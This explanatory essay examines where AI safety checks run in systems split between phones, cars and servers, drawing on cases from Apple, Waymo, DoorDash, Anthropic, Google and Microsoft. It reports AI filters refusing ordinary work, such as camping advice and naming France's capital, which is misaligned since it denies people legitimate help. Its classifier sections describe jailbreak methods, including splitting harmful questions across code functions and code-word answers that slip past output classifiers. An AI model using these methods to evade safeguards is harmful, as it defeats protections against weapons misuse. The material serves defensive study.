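# Where safety checks should run in AI systems split between local devices and remote servers

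## What a safety check is and the places it can run

Many AI systems run partly on a device, such as a phone, car or robot, and partly on a remote server in a data centre, which usually runs a larger model. Engineers call a step on-device when it runs on hardware the user holds or rides in and sends no content to a server. A safety check is any step that can block, alter, flag or stop what an AI system takes in, says or does. Designers of split systems have to decide where each check should run. Some people argue for the server, some for the device, and some for dividing the work between them.

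The division of work between device and server keeps changing. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, found chip makers and Apple pushing routine, private and time-critical work onto local machines while leaving the hardest reasoning to the cloud. Cost drives much of this, since an assistant that reads mail and files all day makes far more paid calls to a server than a chatbot that answers a few questions. The device's memory is the main limit on what can run locally. In June 2026 Apple announced five models, two for its devices and three for its servers. The smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The larger one has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple shrinks its models partly by quantization, which stores these numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Some work has moved from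 device to server. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Macs running macOS 15.4 generated images locally, whereas Apple now has the device send the user's description of the picture to a server.

### Kinds of check

An input filter checks the user's prompt and any document or web page that comes with it, and can block a request before the main model processes it. An output filter checks the model's response and can withhold or change it before the user sees it. Simple filters match words against a list, but many filters now use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that some products filter both inputs and outputs because an innocent request for a picture can still produce an inappropriate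 one, which only an output filter would catch. Output filtering can add delay, because the system may have to hold back the response until the filter has checked it.

A bug report from October 2026 on the Apple Developer Forums' *Foundation Models* board shows both filters at work. A developer had asked Apple's server model to extract basic facts about sunken warships from Wikipedia articles, and received a warning about unsafe content. To find out which filter was responsible, the developer sent the same articles and asked the model to reply only "OK". The model did, so the input filter had passed the text and the output filter had blocked the original answer. With some shorter notes about wrecks, even the "OK" request failed, which suggested that the input filter had blocked them.

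The false positive rate of a check is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, such as facts about a shipwreck, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Making a check stricter lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate. The number of each kind of error that users meet depends on how common harmful items are. In ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts that Artificial Analysis used in its tests, roughly 7 per cent are toxic. On 1,000 such prompts, a check with both rates at 5 per cent would miss 3 or 4 of the 70 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 46 of the 930 harmless ones, so around two in five of its flags would be false.

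Refusal training puts the check inside the main model. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, so the check is part of its weights (parameters) and needs no separate program. The check covers everything the model reads, but it can only stop the model itself from complying, and it does not always succeed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

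A monitor watches behaviour over time and raises an alarm or stops the system. It can connect separate messages, which a filter that reads one message can't do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which of its wires need to touch, though either question alone could come from a hobbyist. Monitors can also follow what a model does. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions to detect possible unauthorized activity. When they detect it, the task may pause in ChatGPT until the user has reviewed it, while for software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

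A physical limit on a machine is the crudest kind of check and involves no interpretation of language. A governor on a delivery robot caps its speed whatever the software commands, even when there is a good reason to go faster. The nearest software equivalent is sandboxing, in which the operator restricts what an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) can access or change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions limits on posting to the internet and on editing a computer's files.

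### A request to a phone assistant

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's software and found that an iPhone uses a local model to proofread a paragraph but sends a long email to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, to be summarised. A background program on the device chooses where to send each request without telling the user, and no setting restricts it to local models. With the newer Siri AI, some of this sorting happens on the server. The October 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that Private Cloud Compute analyses a request to determine, among other things, whether the device can fulfil it.

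The earliest place a check can run is in the app, where the developer can screen text before any model receives it, but only text that passes through that app. The developer may also choose the model, and therefore the checks that come with it. Apple's *Foundation Models* framework, for example, lets developers use the on-device model, Private Cloud Compute or another company's server through one interface. Developers on the Apple Developer Forums report that they can loosen the filters around the on-device model for some tasks, but have no such setting for the server model.

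The operating system sits below the app and can apply one check to many apps. Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation describes an Android system service, AICore, that checks text entering and leaving the phone's local model. An operating system can check actions as well. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes an assistant that can open only the apps the user has allowed and is designed to ask for confirmation before it buys anything. The app or the operating system could also examine the user's own photos or messages for prohibited material before encryption or upload, which is called client-side scanning. Checks can also run in the local model itself, through its refusal training, and perhaps in a guard model small enough to run beside it.

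The phone has to send the email to a server for the summary, but first it verifies the server's attestation, a cryptographic proof that a machine is running a particular, unmodified piece of software. Apple releases the server software in binary form, so researchers can examine the same programs that the proof refers to. Servers can also use attestation to check the apps that call them, and Google offers app developers a service that does this to protect their cloud models from illegitimate callers.

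A related mechanism, the trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change. TechTarget's *trusted execution environment (TEE)* places it on a device's main processor, separate from the main operating system. Servers can have protected areas too. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) describes phones using attestation and encryption to reach a protected part of Google's cloud, whose contents Google says even it cannot see.

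The email passes two stops on its way across the network. A relay run by another company can read the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the contents. Apple's gateway then receives the request without the address and verifies a one-time token, which proves that the sender is allowed to use the service but doesn't reveal who the sender is. A check at this gateway can count requests and reject them, but it cannot read them. Other services decrypt traffic at the gateway, where a filter could read everything.

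Once the server has decrypted the email, an input filter can check it, the main model can decline the task, and an output filter can check the summary. These checks don't have to repeat the phone's work. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a stronger one. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for answering questions, where a small model does the light work and a large one is used only when necessary.

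The last place a safety check can run is an account-level monitor, which looks across many requests from one customer. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk, and gives its monitors more context on them. Apple deliberately gave up most of this ability by designing its servers so that they could not tie a request to a person. Its remaining checks of this kind mostly count requests. Dittmar and colleagues sent about 1,000 requests with one device credential before the server blocked it until the next day, and only 400 in a day could trigger a block of one to two months. Each encrypted request also contains the credential so that Apple could act on abuse, though the company says it does not yet use it that way.

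### A car at a dark traffic light

In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars have an onboard rule to treat a junction with a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the car may request a confirmation check. InsideEVs reported that human operators had to review each request and tell the car what to do. The industry calls this remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise a driverless vehicle, usually without steering it.

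The time between sending a request and getting the result is called latency. (Some network figures give one-way latency, which leaves out the reply.) In ordinary traffic the wait may be barely noticeable. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo concedes that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

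Designers choose whether a check fails open, meaning the action proceeds when the check is unavailable, or fails closed, meaning the action is blocked. In a small example of failing closed, recorded in a log on the Apple Developer Forums, the safety model was missing from a developer's simulated device and the software refused requests as possibly unsafe. Driverless cars similarly generally stop when their software is uncertain, according to Fortune (2025), which interviewed the vehicle-safety expert Philip Koopman about the outage.

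Stopping is less safe for a car than refusing a request is for a summarising tool, because a taxi that halts in a junction can delay a fire engine. Designers therefore specify a minimal risk condition, the state a driverless vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue, such as parked at the roadside. As the outage went on, Waymo paused the service and directed the whole fleet to pull over and park, a server-side check that overrides every car at once. Waymo's planned remedy moves more of the judgement on board, with an update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

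### Five points of disagreement

People who disagree about where a check should run mostly differ over these questions:

1. How well does the check judge, counting both misses and false positives?
2. How fast is it, and how much delay can the task bear?
3. Who can alter it or switch it off?
4. Who sees the data that it reads?
5. What happens when the connection drops or the check itself breaks?

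## The case for checking on the server

The companies that serve the most capable models over the internet run their main safety checks in data centres, close to the models. A server can run a larger judge model than a phone can. When a check is wrong, the company can replace it once for everyone, in principle within hours. Attackers can't inspect the check's rules or thresholds, and can only send it prompts and watch what happens. The server also receives traffic from every account, so checks there can detect patterns that no single device would show.

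Supporters of server-side checks don't claim that they are unbeatable. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an announcement from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round a model's safeguards across a field of harmful questions. Anthropic aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. That plan only works if someone can watch the attacker's attempts, which is much easier on a server.

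### The pipeline, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that Anthropic built for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An input classifier, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful requests, first checks the user's prompt. It also looks for attempts to set up a code, because a coded answer might slip past a later check. If the prompt passes, the main model starts writing its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

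After each token, an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given only the part written so far. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the server stops the stream. The user sees text immediately instead of waiting for the full answer to be checked, but each estimate is based on incomplete evidence. The check also depends on the surrounding software. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

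Many pipelines are cascades that escalate doubtful cases to a stronger model, with human reviewers as the last stage. People are too slow to read every message before delivery, so they review severe or repeated cases and decide what to do about the accounts involved.

### DoorDash's chat filter

The delivery company DoorDash runs a pipeline of this kind on the chat between customers and couriers. In a 2026 talk called *SafeChat*, Pereira, an engineer at the company, said the chat carries over 4 million messages a day. Pereira said some colleagues first proposed sending every message to a large language model, but each call would have taken 2 to 10 seconds and the calls would have cost too much.

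An earlier article by Pereira (2025), also titled *SafeChat*, explains what the team did instead. A free moderation service, set to flag anything remotely suspicious, cleared about 90 per cent of messages. A fast language model examined the rest and left only about 0.2 per cent for a slower, more precise one. After several months the team had about 10 million examples, which it used to train a small classifier. That classifier replaced the first two models and now handles 99.8 per cent of messages. It answers in under 300 milliseconds for most messages, but those it flags can take up to three seconds. In the talk, Pereira said more loosely that "less than 10%" of messages go to the language model. At 4 million messages a day, 0.2 per cent would be 8,000 calls and 10 per cent would be 400,000, so the saving is large but its size is unclear.

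The language model scores each message for profanity, threats and sexual content, and DoorDash uses the scores to decide how to respond. It masks a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insult entirely. After a threat, it also lets the recipient cancel the order without paying.

Low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by 50 per cent after the launch, according to Pereira. This figure is more useful than an accuracy score because it measures what happened to people. But it compares incidents before and after the launch without a control group, so other changes at DoorDash may explain part of the fall. The article also gives no figure for severe incidents.

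The small classifier also limits what the larger model can catch. Abusive messages written in abbreviations got through because the classifier rated them safe and never passed them to the larger model. The team discovered this from cases that had reached its human safety staff, collected more examples and retrained the classifier, which is now in its ninth version. DoorDash's system is therefore mixed evidence for using a larger model, because the small classifier decides nearly every case and much of the server's value comes from gathering the complaints used to train it.

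### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic faces a harder problem, because its attackers are more determined and a single successful attack could matter more. The "constitution" in Constitutional Classifiers is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining household chemicals is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A model without refusal training writes sample prompts and answers of both kinds, and the team adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

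Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to extract answers to ten questions about weapons. In more than an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more often than later versions did.

The team then trained improved classifiers to block content about chemical weapons and tested them on automatically generated attacks. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95 per cent of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7 per cent. The long human test used a different system, so the 2025 results don't establish that one system can both pass such a test and keep these increases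 tolerable.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first describes attacks that broke the earlier design. One attack split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Another had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the output classifier did not flag the answer. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Two that combined split questions with disguised answers cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent, though other attacks might reduce it less.

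Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It made jailbreaks harder to find but used 50 per cent more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Because the probe needs the main model's internal numbers, it has to run wherever that model runs.

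The table compares the four systems the team tested. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
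| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the firmest result. The final system needs about one fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs, and nearly one thirtieth of what the older design needs. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture. These rates also count all refusals, right or wrong. The final system's rate comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without affecting what users saw.

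The evidence on jailbreaks is promising but thin. Attackers succeeded one, two and five times against the three newer systems, so chance could easily account for the differences, and the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

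### Fable 5 and the speed of correction

A refusal rate as low as one query in 2,000 is easier to achieve when the forbidden subject is narrow. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user receives a notice. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This requires keeping a second large model available, which is far easier in a data centre than on a phone.

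Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Even allowing for the many queries in a session, that suggests they triggered much more often than the weapons classifiers. Anthropic deliberately sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous.

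The same document describes a real correction. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. On 30 June the company announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it restored access the next day. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

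So the company could withdraw the model from everyone almost at once, but the correction took up to 18 days, some of which it spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Installing a new classifier on servers may well take only hours, but first somebody has to understand the attack, train the classifier against it and check what else it blocks. Anthropic now plans to start deploying preliminary measures immediately once it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, though that commitment covers only when the work starts.

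A server also makes it easy to loosen a check that is too strict. In September 2026, Anthropic announced 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent fewer per session on cybersecurity (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Developers had complained about the interventions, and some were looking for alternatives to Claude partly because of them, but the reductions took almost three months to arrive.

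### Hidden rules

Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their description to protect the system. Secrecy slows attackers down. Someone who has a copy of a classifier, as with downloadable weights, can try variations in private, but an attacker facing a server has to send every attempt to the company that runs it. When Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack the older design, the testers found four universal jailbreaks and reported that these took 27 hours to find on average. That gives a company time to notice an attack if it is monitoring the attempts.

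The secrecy also hurts honest users. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but had limited some research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2, as Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*. Users have no good way to check either statement, because a hidden filter, a limit from training and an ordinary mistake can all look the same to them. Notices like those in Fable 5 reduce the suspicion without revealing any threshold, but they also show attackers which attempts failed.

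### Patterns across accounts

A DoorDash courier deals with a customer for 40 minutes at most, so the courier can't know that the same customer abused three other couriers last week. The company can see those earlier incidents, and its safety staff may suspend or remove people for repeated offences. Detecting repeated abuse across separate interactions is probably the hardest of the server's advantages to reproduce on a device, because the device doesn't have the information.

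For its most capable models, Anthropic now requires 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. It wants the records partly to find attacks that run across many requests, and partly to find false positives. In distillation, for example, a single request may look like an ordinary question, and only the volume and pattern of requests reveal the purpose. Anthropic said the rule would help but gave no evidence of how many attacks such records reveal.

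A company also gets this benefit only if it can connect requests, which the design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute largely rules out. Connecting requests requires the company to keep what people write, at least for a while.

### Which server?

A request can pass through several companies' servers on its way to a model, and each company may apply different checks or none. Cloudflare, for example, sells a gateway that sits between an app and the companies whose models it uses. Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, explains that the gateway can run prompts and responses through Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. The app's developer chooses which kinds of content to look for and whether to block or just flag them, and can turn the feature off. Two apps that use the same model may therefore protect their users very differently.

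A company's own chatbot can also differ from its developer interface, through which other software calls the same model. Chatbots can have moderation filters and written instructions that the developer interface lacks, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce chatbots' behaviour with the settings that developers can control. Outsiders could not tell whether a difference came from the model, its instructions or some component in between. A good safety score for the chatbot or the developer interface is therefore weak evidence about the other.

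This gap became a public dispute during the 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services on common voter questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

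Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during a nonprofit's test because part of it used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. NPR reported both statements in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. If Anthropic is right, people who ask about voting in an app built on the developer interface may lack the protection that users of Claude's own chatbot have. But the chatbot's safeguards made little difference if the nonprofit is right. Anthropic had tested two Claude models in the spring and found that they searched the web on 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms, but a model can search and still give an outdated answer.

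The companies had offered a similar explanation in 2024, after journalists using developer interfaces got wrong answers about voting. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a follow-up test in which the journalists put six questions to each of four consumer chatbots. Meta's and Google's chatbots now consistently sent people elsewhere for voting information, so those two companies' consumer products did behave differently from their developer interfaces. Claude and ChatGPT gave some better answers than before, but never linked to the voting sites that their makers had promised to recommend. Anthropic blamed bugs for the delay.

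A company can close part of this gap by attaching a check to the model itself, so that it applies however a request arrives. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule works this way. Such a rule can't cover a request that a phone's local model handles alone, because the server never receives it.

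## The case for checking on the device

When a phone's local model handles a request alone, only a check on the phone can read the exchange. A photo in an end-to-end encrypted message passes through servers that can't decrypt it, so any check has to run on the sender's or the recipient's device. A remote check can also come too late. A car braking for a pedestrian can't wait for an answer from a data centre, and nobody can reliably take back a picture after sending it. Some secure sites have no internet connection.

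The best-known supporters of local checks are Apple and Google, whose operating systems run most smartphones. In their own documents, both companies mainly cite privacy. Apple assures parents that it "doesn't get access to the photos or videos" that its child-safety feature examines. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes protecting privacy "by processing everything on-device". Organisations with isolated networks favour local checks because they can't reach an outside server.

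### Photos on a child's phone

Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nudity in photos and videos on children's devices. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Communication Safety*, explicit images are often used to coerce minors, and Apple wanted to interrupt the exchange of these images without reading encrypted messages. The feature is on by default for under-18s with a child account in a family group, but parents can turn it off.

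The check starts when a child receives a picture, or tries to send one, in a supported app such as Messages, AirDrop or a shared photo album. If a classifier on the device detects apparent nudity, the device blurs the picture and shows a warning before the child can view it. The child can message a trusted adult, leave the conversation, block the contact or read advice.

A child who still wants to see the picture has to confirm the choice. If the parents have set a passcode for the phone's parental controls, a parent also has to enter it for a child under 13, while a teenager can go ahead alone. When a child tries to send a picture, the warning appears before anything leaves the phone and suggests letting a parent look first.

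Live video requires a continuous check. Analytics Insight's *iOS 26 Beta Brings FaceTime Nudity Detection That Pauses Calls Automatically* describes a test version of iOS 26 in which FaceTime paused both sound and picture when it detected nudity. The user could then resume the call or hang up.

Apple extended the check to gore and violence in iOS 27, released in September 2026. The gore and violence check covers recorded FaceTime video messages but not live calls. Parents also gained a slider that gradually reveals a blurred picture, so they can decide whether their child may see it without having to see all of it themselves.

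Apple receives neither the picture nor any signal that the check found something, unless the child chooses to report the sender. The child can do this when the check detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, and the report includes the content for Apple to review. Apple may then act against the sender's account or inform the police. When Apple introduced these reports in Australia in 2024, each one also included the messages just before and after the picture and contact details for both accounts. Apple (2026) promised to extend its reporting tools worldwide.

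An early design would also have notified parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent a flagged picture. In August 2021 more than 90 organisations objected, partly because the adult in charge of the family account might be abusive. Apple dropped the notification before launch. It later abandoned a separate plan to scan photos being uploaded to iCloud for known abuse images. That plan had set off a wider dispute over scanning that reports what it finds to others.

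This privacy makes quality control harder. Without a signal from the phones, Apple can't directly count how often the check triggers or how often it is wrong. DoorDash found what its classifier was missing by studying abuse that its safety staff had seen. Apple's report option appears only after the check has detected nudity, so users can't use it to report pictures that the check missed.

Apple treats content differently when users make it public. Starting with iOS 27.3, Apple will be able to access photos and files that people share through iCloud with "Anyone with the link" and check them for harmful content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Will Check Public iCloud Links for Harmful Content* (2026). Apple has not defined "harmful" here.

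### Apps outside Apple's control

Other apps can use Apple's classifier through the SensitiveContentAnalysis framework. The framework examines a picture on the phone and indicates whether the app should blur it discreetly, as for an adult, or show the fuller warning meant for children. The check works only if the app's maker adopts the framework and the user or parent has turned on the relevant setting. Apple's developer licence also forbids apps from sending any information off the device about whether the framework found nudity. A messaging company can therefore use the check to warn a child, but not to identify an adult who sends such pictures to many children.

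This voluntary arrangement drew the main criticism of Apple's 2026 features. Richard Pursey, who runs the British company SafeToNet, called them "genuine progress" in an interview for TechRadar's *Apple’s new Child Safety features ‘don't get to where the harm is’*. But he said protection outside Apple's own apps depends on companies such as Meta and TikTok building it, and that parents can't tell which apps have done so. The camera also remains unprotected, so a child can still take the picture.

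SafeToNet sells an alternative called HarmBlock, which blocks sexual images across a whole phone, including in the camera and live streams. Pursey therefore has a commercial interest in the argument. HarmBlock already runs on one phone, the HMD Fuse, which is some evidence that a device-wide check is feasible, but Pursey gave no error rates for it.

The UK government takes much the same view. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to set out how they would stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies had made "significant commitments" but had not gone far enough, and promised a law. She also wants apps used by children to block nudity themselves (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*).

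The principles in the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* require blocking to cover "all device features, including the camera and third-party apps". The camera matters because children take many of these pictures themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, found self-generated content in 91 per cent of child sexual abuse reports in 2024.

Apple responded that Communication Safety now works with some third-party apps and that it had shared with UK officials its plans to strengthen the feature, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. Apple's Ann Thai had said at the June launch that the company believes "every app has the same responsibility" to give children suitable experiences. That is a reasonable view of who should act, but it doesn't help children who use apps without such a check.

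Moving the check to a server wouldn't solve this problem. Pursey and the government both want the device to check more, and only the device can stop a picture at the camera. But Apple's current feature lets a teenager dismiss a mistaken warning, while the planned law would require blocking for everyone under 18, so errors would be harder to override. The companies have raised the example of someone sending a picture to a doctor. An adult could verify their age and send it, but a 16-year-old with a rash could not if the filter mistook the picture for prohibited nudity.

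### A warning during a phone call

Google's Scam Detection monitors for conversations that begin innocently and turn into fraud. Older spam protection acts mainly before a conversation starts, so it does little about a caller who seems genuine for the first five minutes.

For phone calls, the feature is off by default, and it never runs on calls with saved contacts. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, when a call could be a scam, the phone beeps at the start and every few minutes so that everyone on the line knows the feature is running. A model on the phone analyses the conversation. If the caller asks for gift cards to pay for a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. The user can tap "Not a scam" to dismiss the warning or "End call" to hang up.

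The feature only warns the user, so a false alarm interrupts the call but doesn't end it. The phone doesn't store audio or transcripts or send them to Google. At the launch, Google (2024) said that nobody can retrieve the audio or a transcript after the call.

The version for text messages is on by default. Google explains that phones already store messages, whereas a call normally leaves no recording. The feature looks for suspicious patterns in conversations with people who aren't in the user's contacts. If it finds one, it warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. A report sends the sender's details and recent messages to Google and the phone carriers.

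Google says that all of Scam Detection's analysis stays on the phone. However, The Stack noticed that Google says it "may also ephemerally process the contents of unencrypted messages" to detect spam. The promise may therefore not apply to every spam check in the same app.

Privacy is a stronger reason than speed to check phone calls for fraud on the device. A server would need to receive the audio of people's calls to run the same check. Speed matters less because a fraudulent call can last many minutes, so a warning from a server would often still be useful after a few seconds.

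The quality of the protection depends on the phone. Google tested Gemini Nano, its on-device language model, on the Pixel 9 and smaller models on phones back to the Pixel 6. Gemini Nano performed better, so Google initially expanded the test only to the Pixel 9 and later Pixels. Owners of older Pixels in the United States can now use the feature too, but still with the smaller models. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced call warnings for Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States and a Gemini model for messages on the latest phones in three countries. That model is meant to recognise slower frauds, such as a false romance that leads to a fake investment. A server could run the same model for people with old phones.

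There is little public evidence of how well Scam Detection works. Google describes an IT professional who hung up on a fake bank call after seeing the warning, and cites a survey of test users without giving its figures. It also paid for a comparison in which Android phones scored highest for fraud protection, but this covered features that are on by default, so it presumably left out the call warnings. None of this evidence includes a miss rate or a false positive rate.

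### A site with no connection

Microsoft has published such rates for a local check, though from a small test. Its *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment* is a decision record, a document in which engineers explain a technical choice. It concerns high-security sites that restrict internet access, where Microsoft's cloud moderation service can't work, so the engineers wanted "a fully local guardrails solution". The check might run on a server in the building instead of a handheld device, but the content stays on the site.

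One study compared two guard models from Meta: Llama Guard 3 1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3 8B, which Cloudflare offers in its gateway.

| | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.61% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate | 19% | 38% |
| Median time per check | 0.02 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Time within which 99% of checks finish | 0.04 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
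| Difficulty of setting up | Low | High |

Given 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, the smaller model would wrongly flag about 6 of the harmless prompts and miss 19 of the harmful ones. The larger model would wrongly flag 2 and miss 38. The engineers chose the smaller model because it was faster and easier to install, and they considered its error rates acceptable.

Surprisingly, the larger model missed twice as much. It may flag content less readily, which would explain both its lower false positive rate and its higher miss rate. In that case the figures reflect how strict the models are as much as how well they tell safe content from unsafe, and they don't show that small guard models are generally better at this.

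The test data also included so few examples that chance could explain the gap between the models' false positive rates. The main test set was AgentHarm, 416 examples from the UK's AI Safety Institute on subjects such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The team added its own reference set to look for misses. Even if all 416 AgentHarm examples were harmless, a false positive rate of 0.61 per cent would mean only two or three mistakes.

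The engineers rejected one dataset of 44,000 examples because its licence was too restrictive, and another of about 10,000 because they couldn't determine its licence. They put off testing prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to redirect the model that reads it. They also left more languages for later.

Missing 19 per cent of harmful prompts would be a poor result for a service that could call a stronger model, but this site had few practical alternatives. The team briefly considered adapting Phi-3.5-mini, a small general-purpose Microsoft model, but it needed too much computing power and its answers were hard to interpret with software. A guard model that catches about four in five harmful prompts is still much better than none, provided the site's operators know its miss rate.

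### Guardrails that come with the phone's model

Most app developers don't run tests like Microsoft's. They can use the phone's built-in model, through Apple's Foundation Models framework or Android's AICore, and rely on the filters that come with it. A solo developer can therefore offer a local assistant without building a safety system, and the app's users don't have to send their text to anyone.

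The disadvantage is that one company's mistake affects every app that relies on the model. During testing of iOS 26 in 2025, developers complained in an Apple forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, that the filters rejected mainstream political news and articles about someone's death. One developer was building a camping assistant, a natural use for a model that works offline, and the filters blocked more than half of the prompts, including some about purifying water and where to pitch a tent. Another found that the third test version refused to name the capital of France but would answer the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that the names of real countries had triggered a politics filter.

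The complaints had some effect. By the fourth test version, the questions about real capitals worked. An Apple engineer apologised, asked for examples of false refusals and said the team was working to reduce them. The engineer also pointed developers to a setting called permissive content transformations, for apps that summarise or otherwise transform existing text, such as news articles. Even with this setting, the main model may still refuse because of its refusal training.

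It is less clear how much the setting relaxes the guardrails. The engineer described it as turning them off, but *Safety and Best Practices*, an independent developer's guide, describes a narrower change, in which the system more often tries to produce a safer version of the text instead of returning an error.

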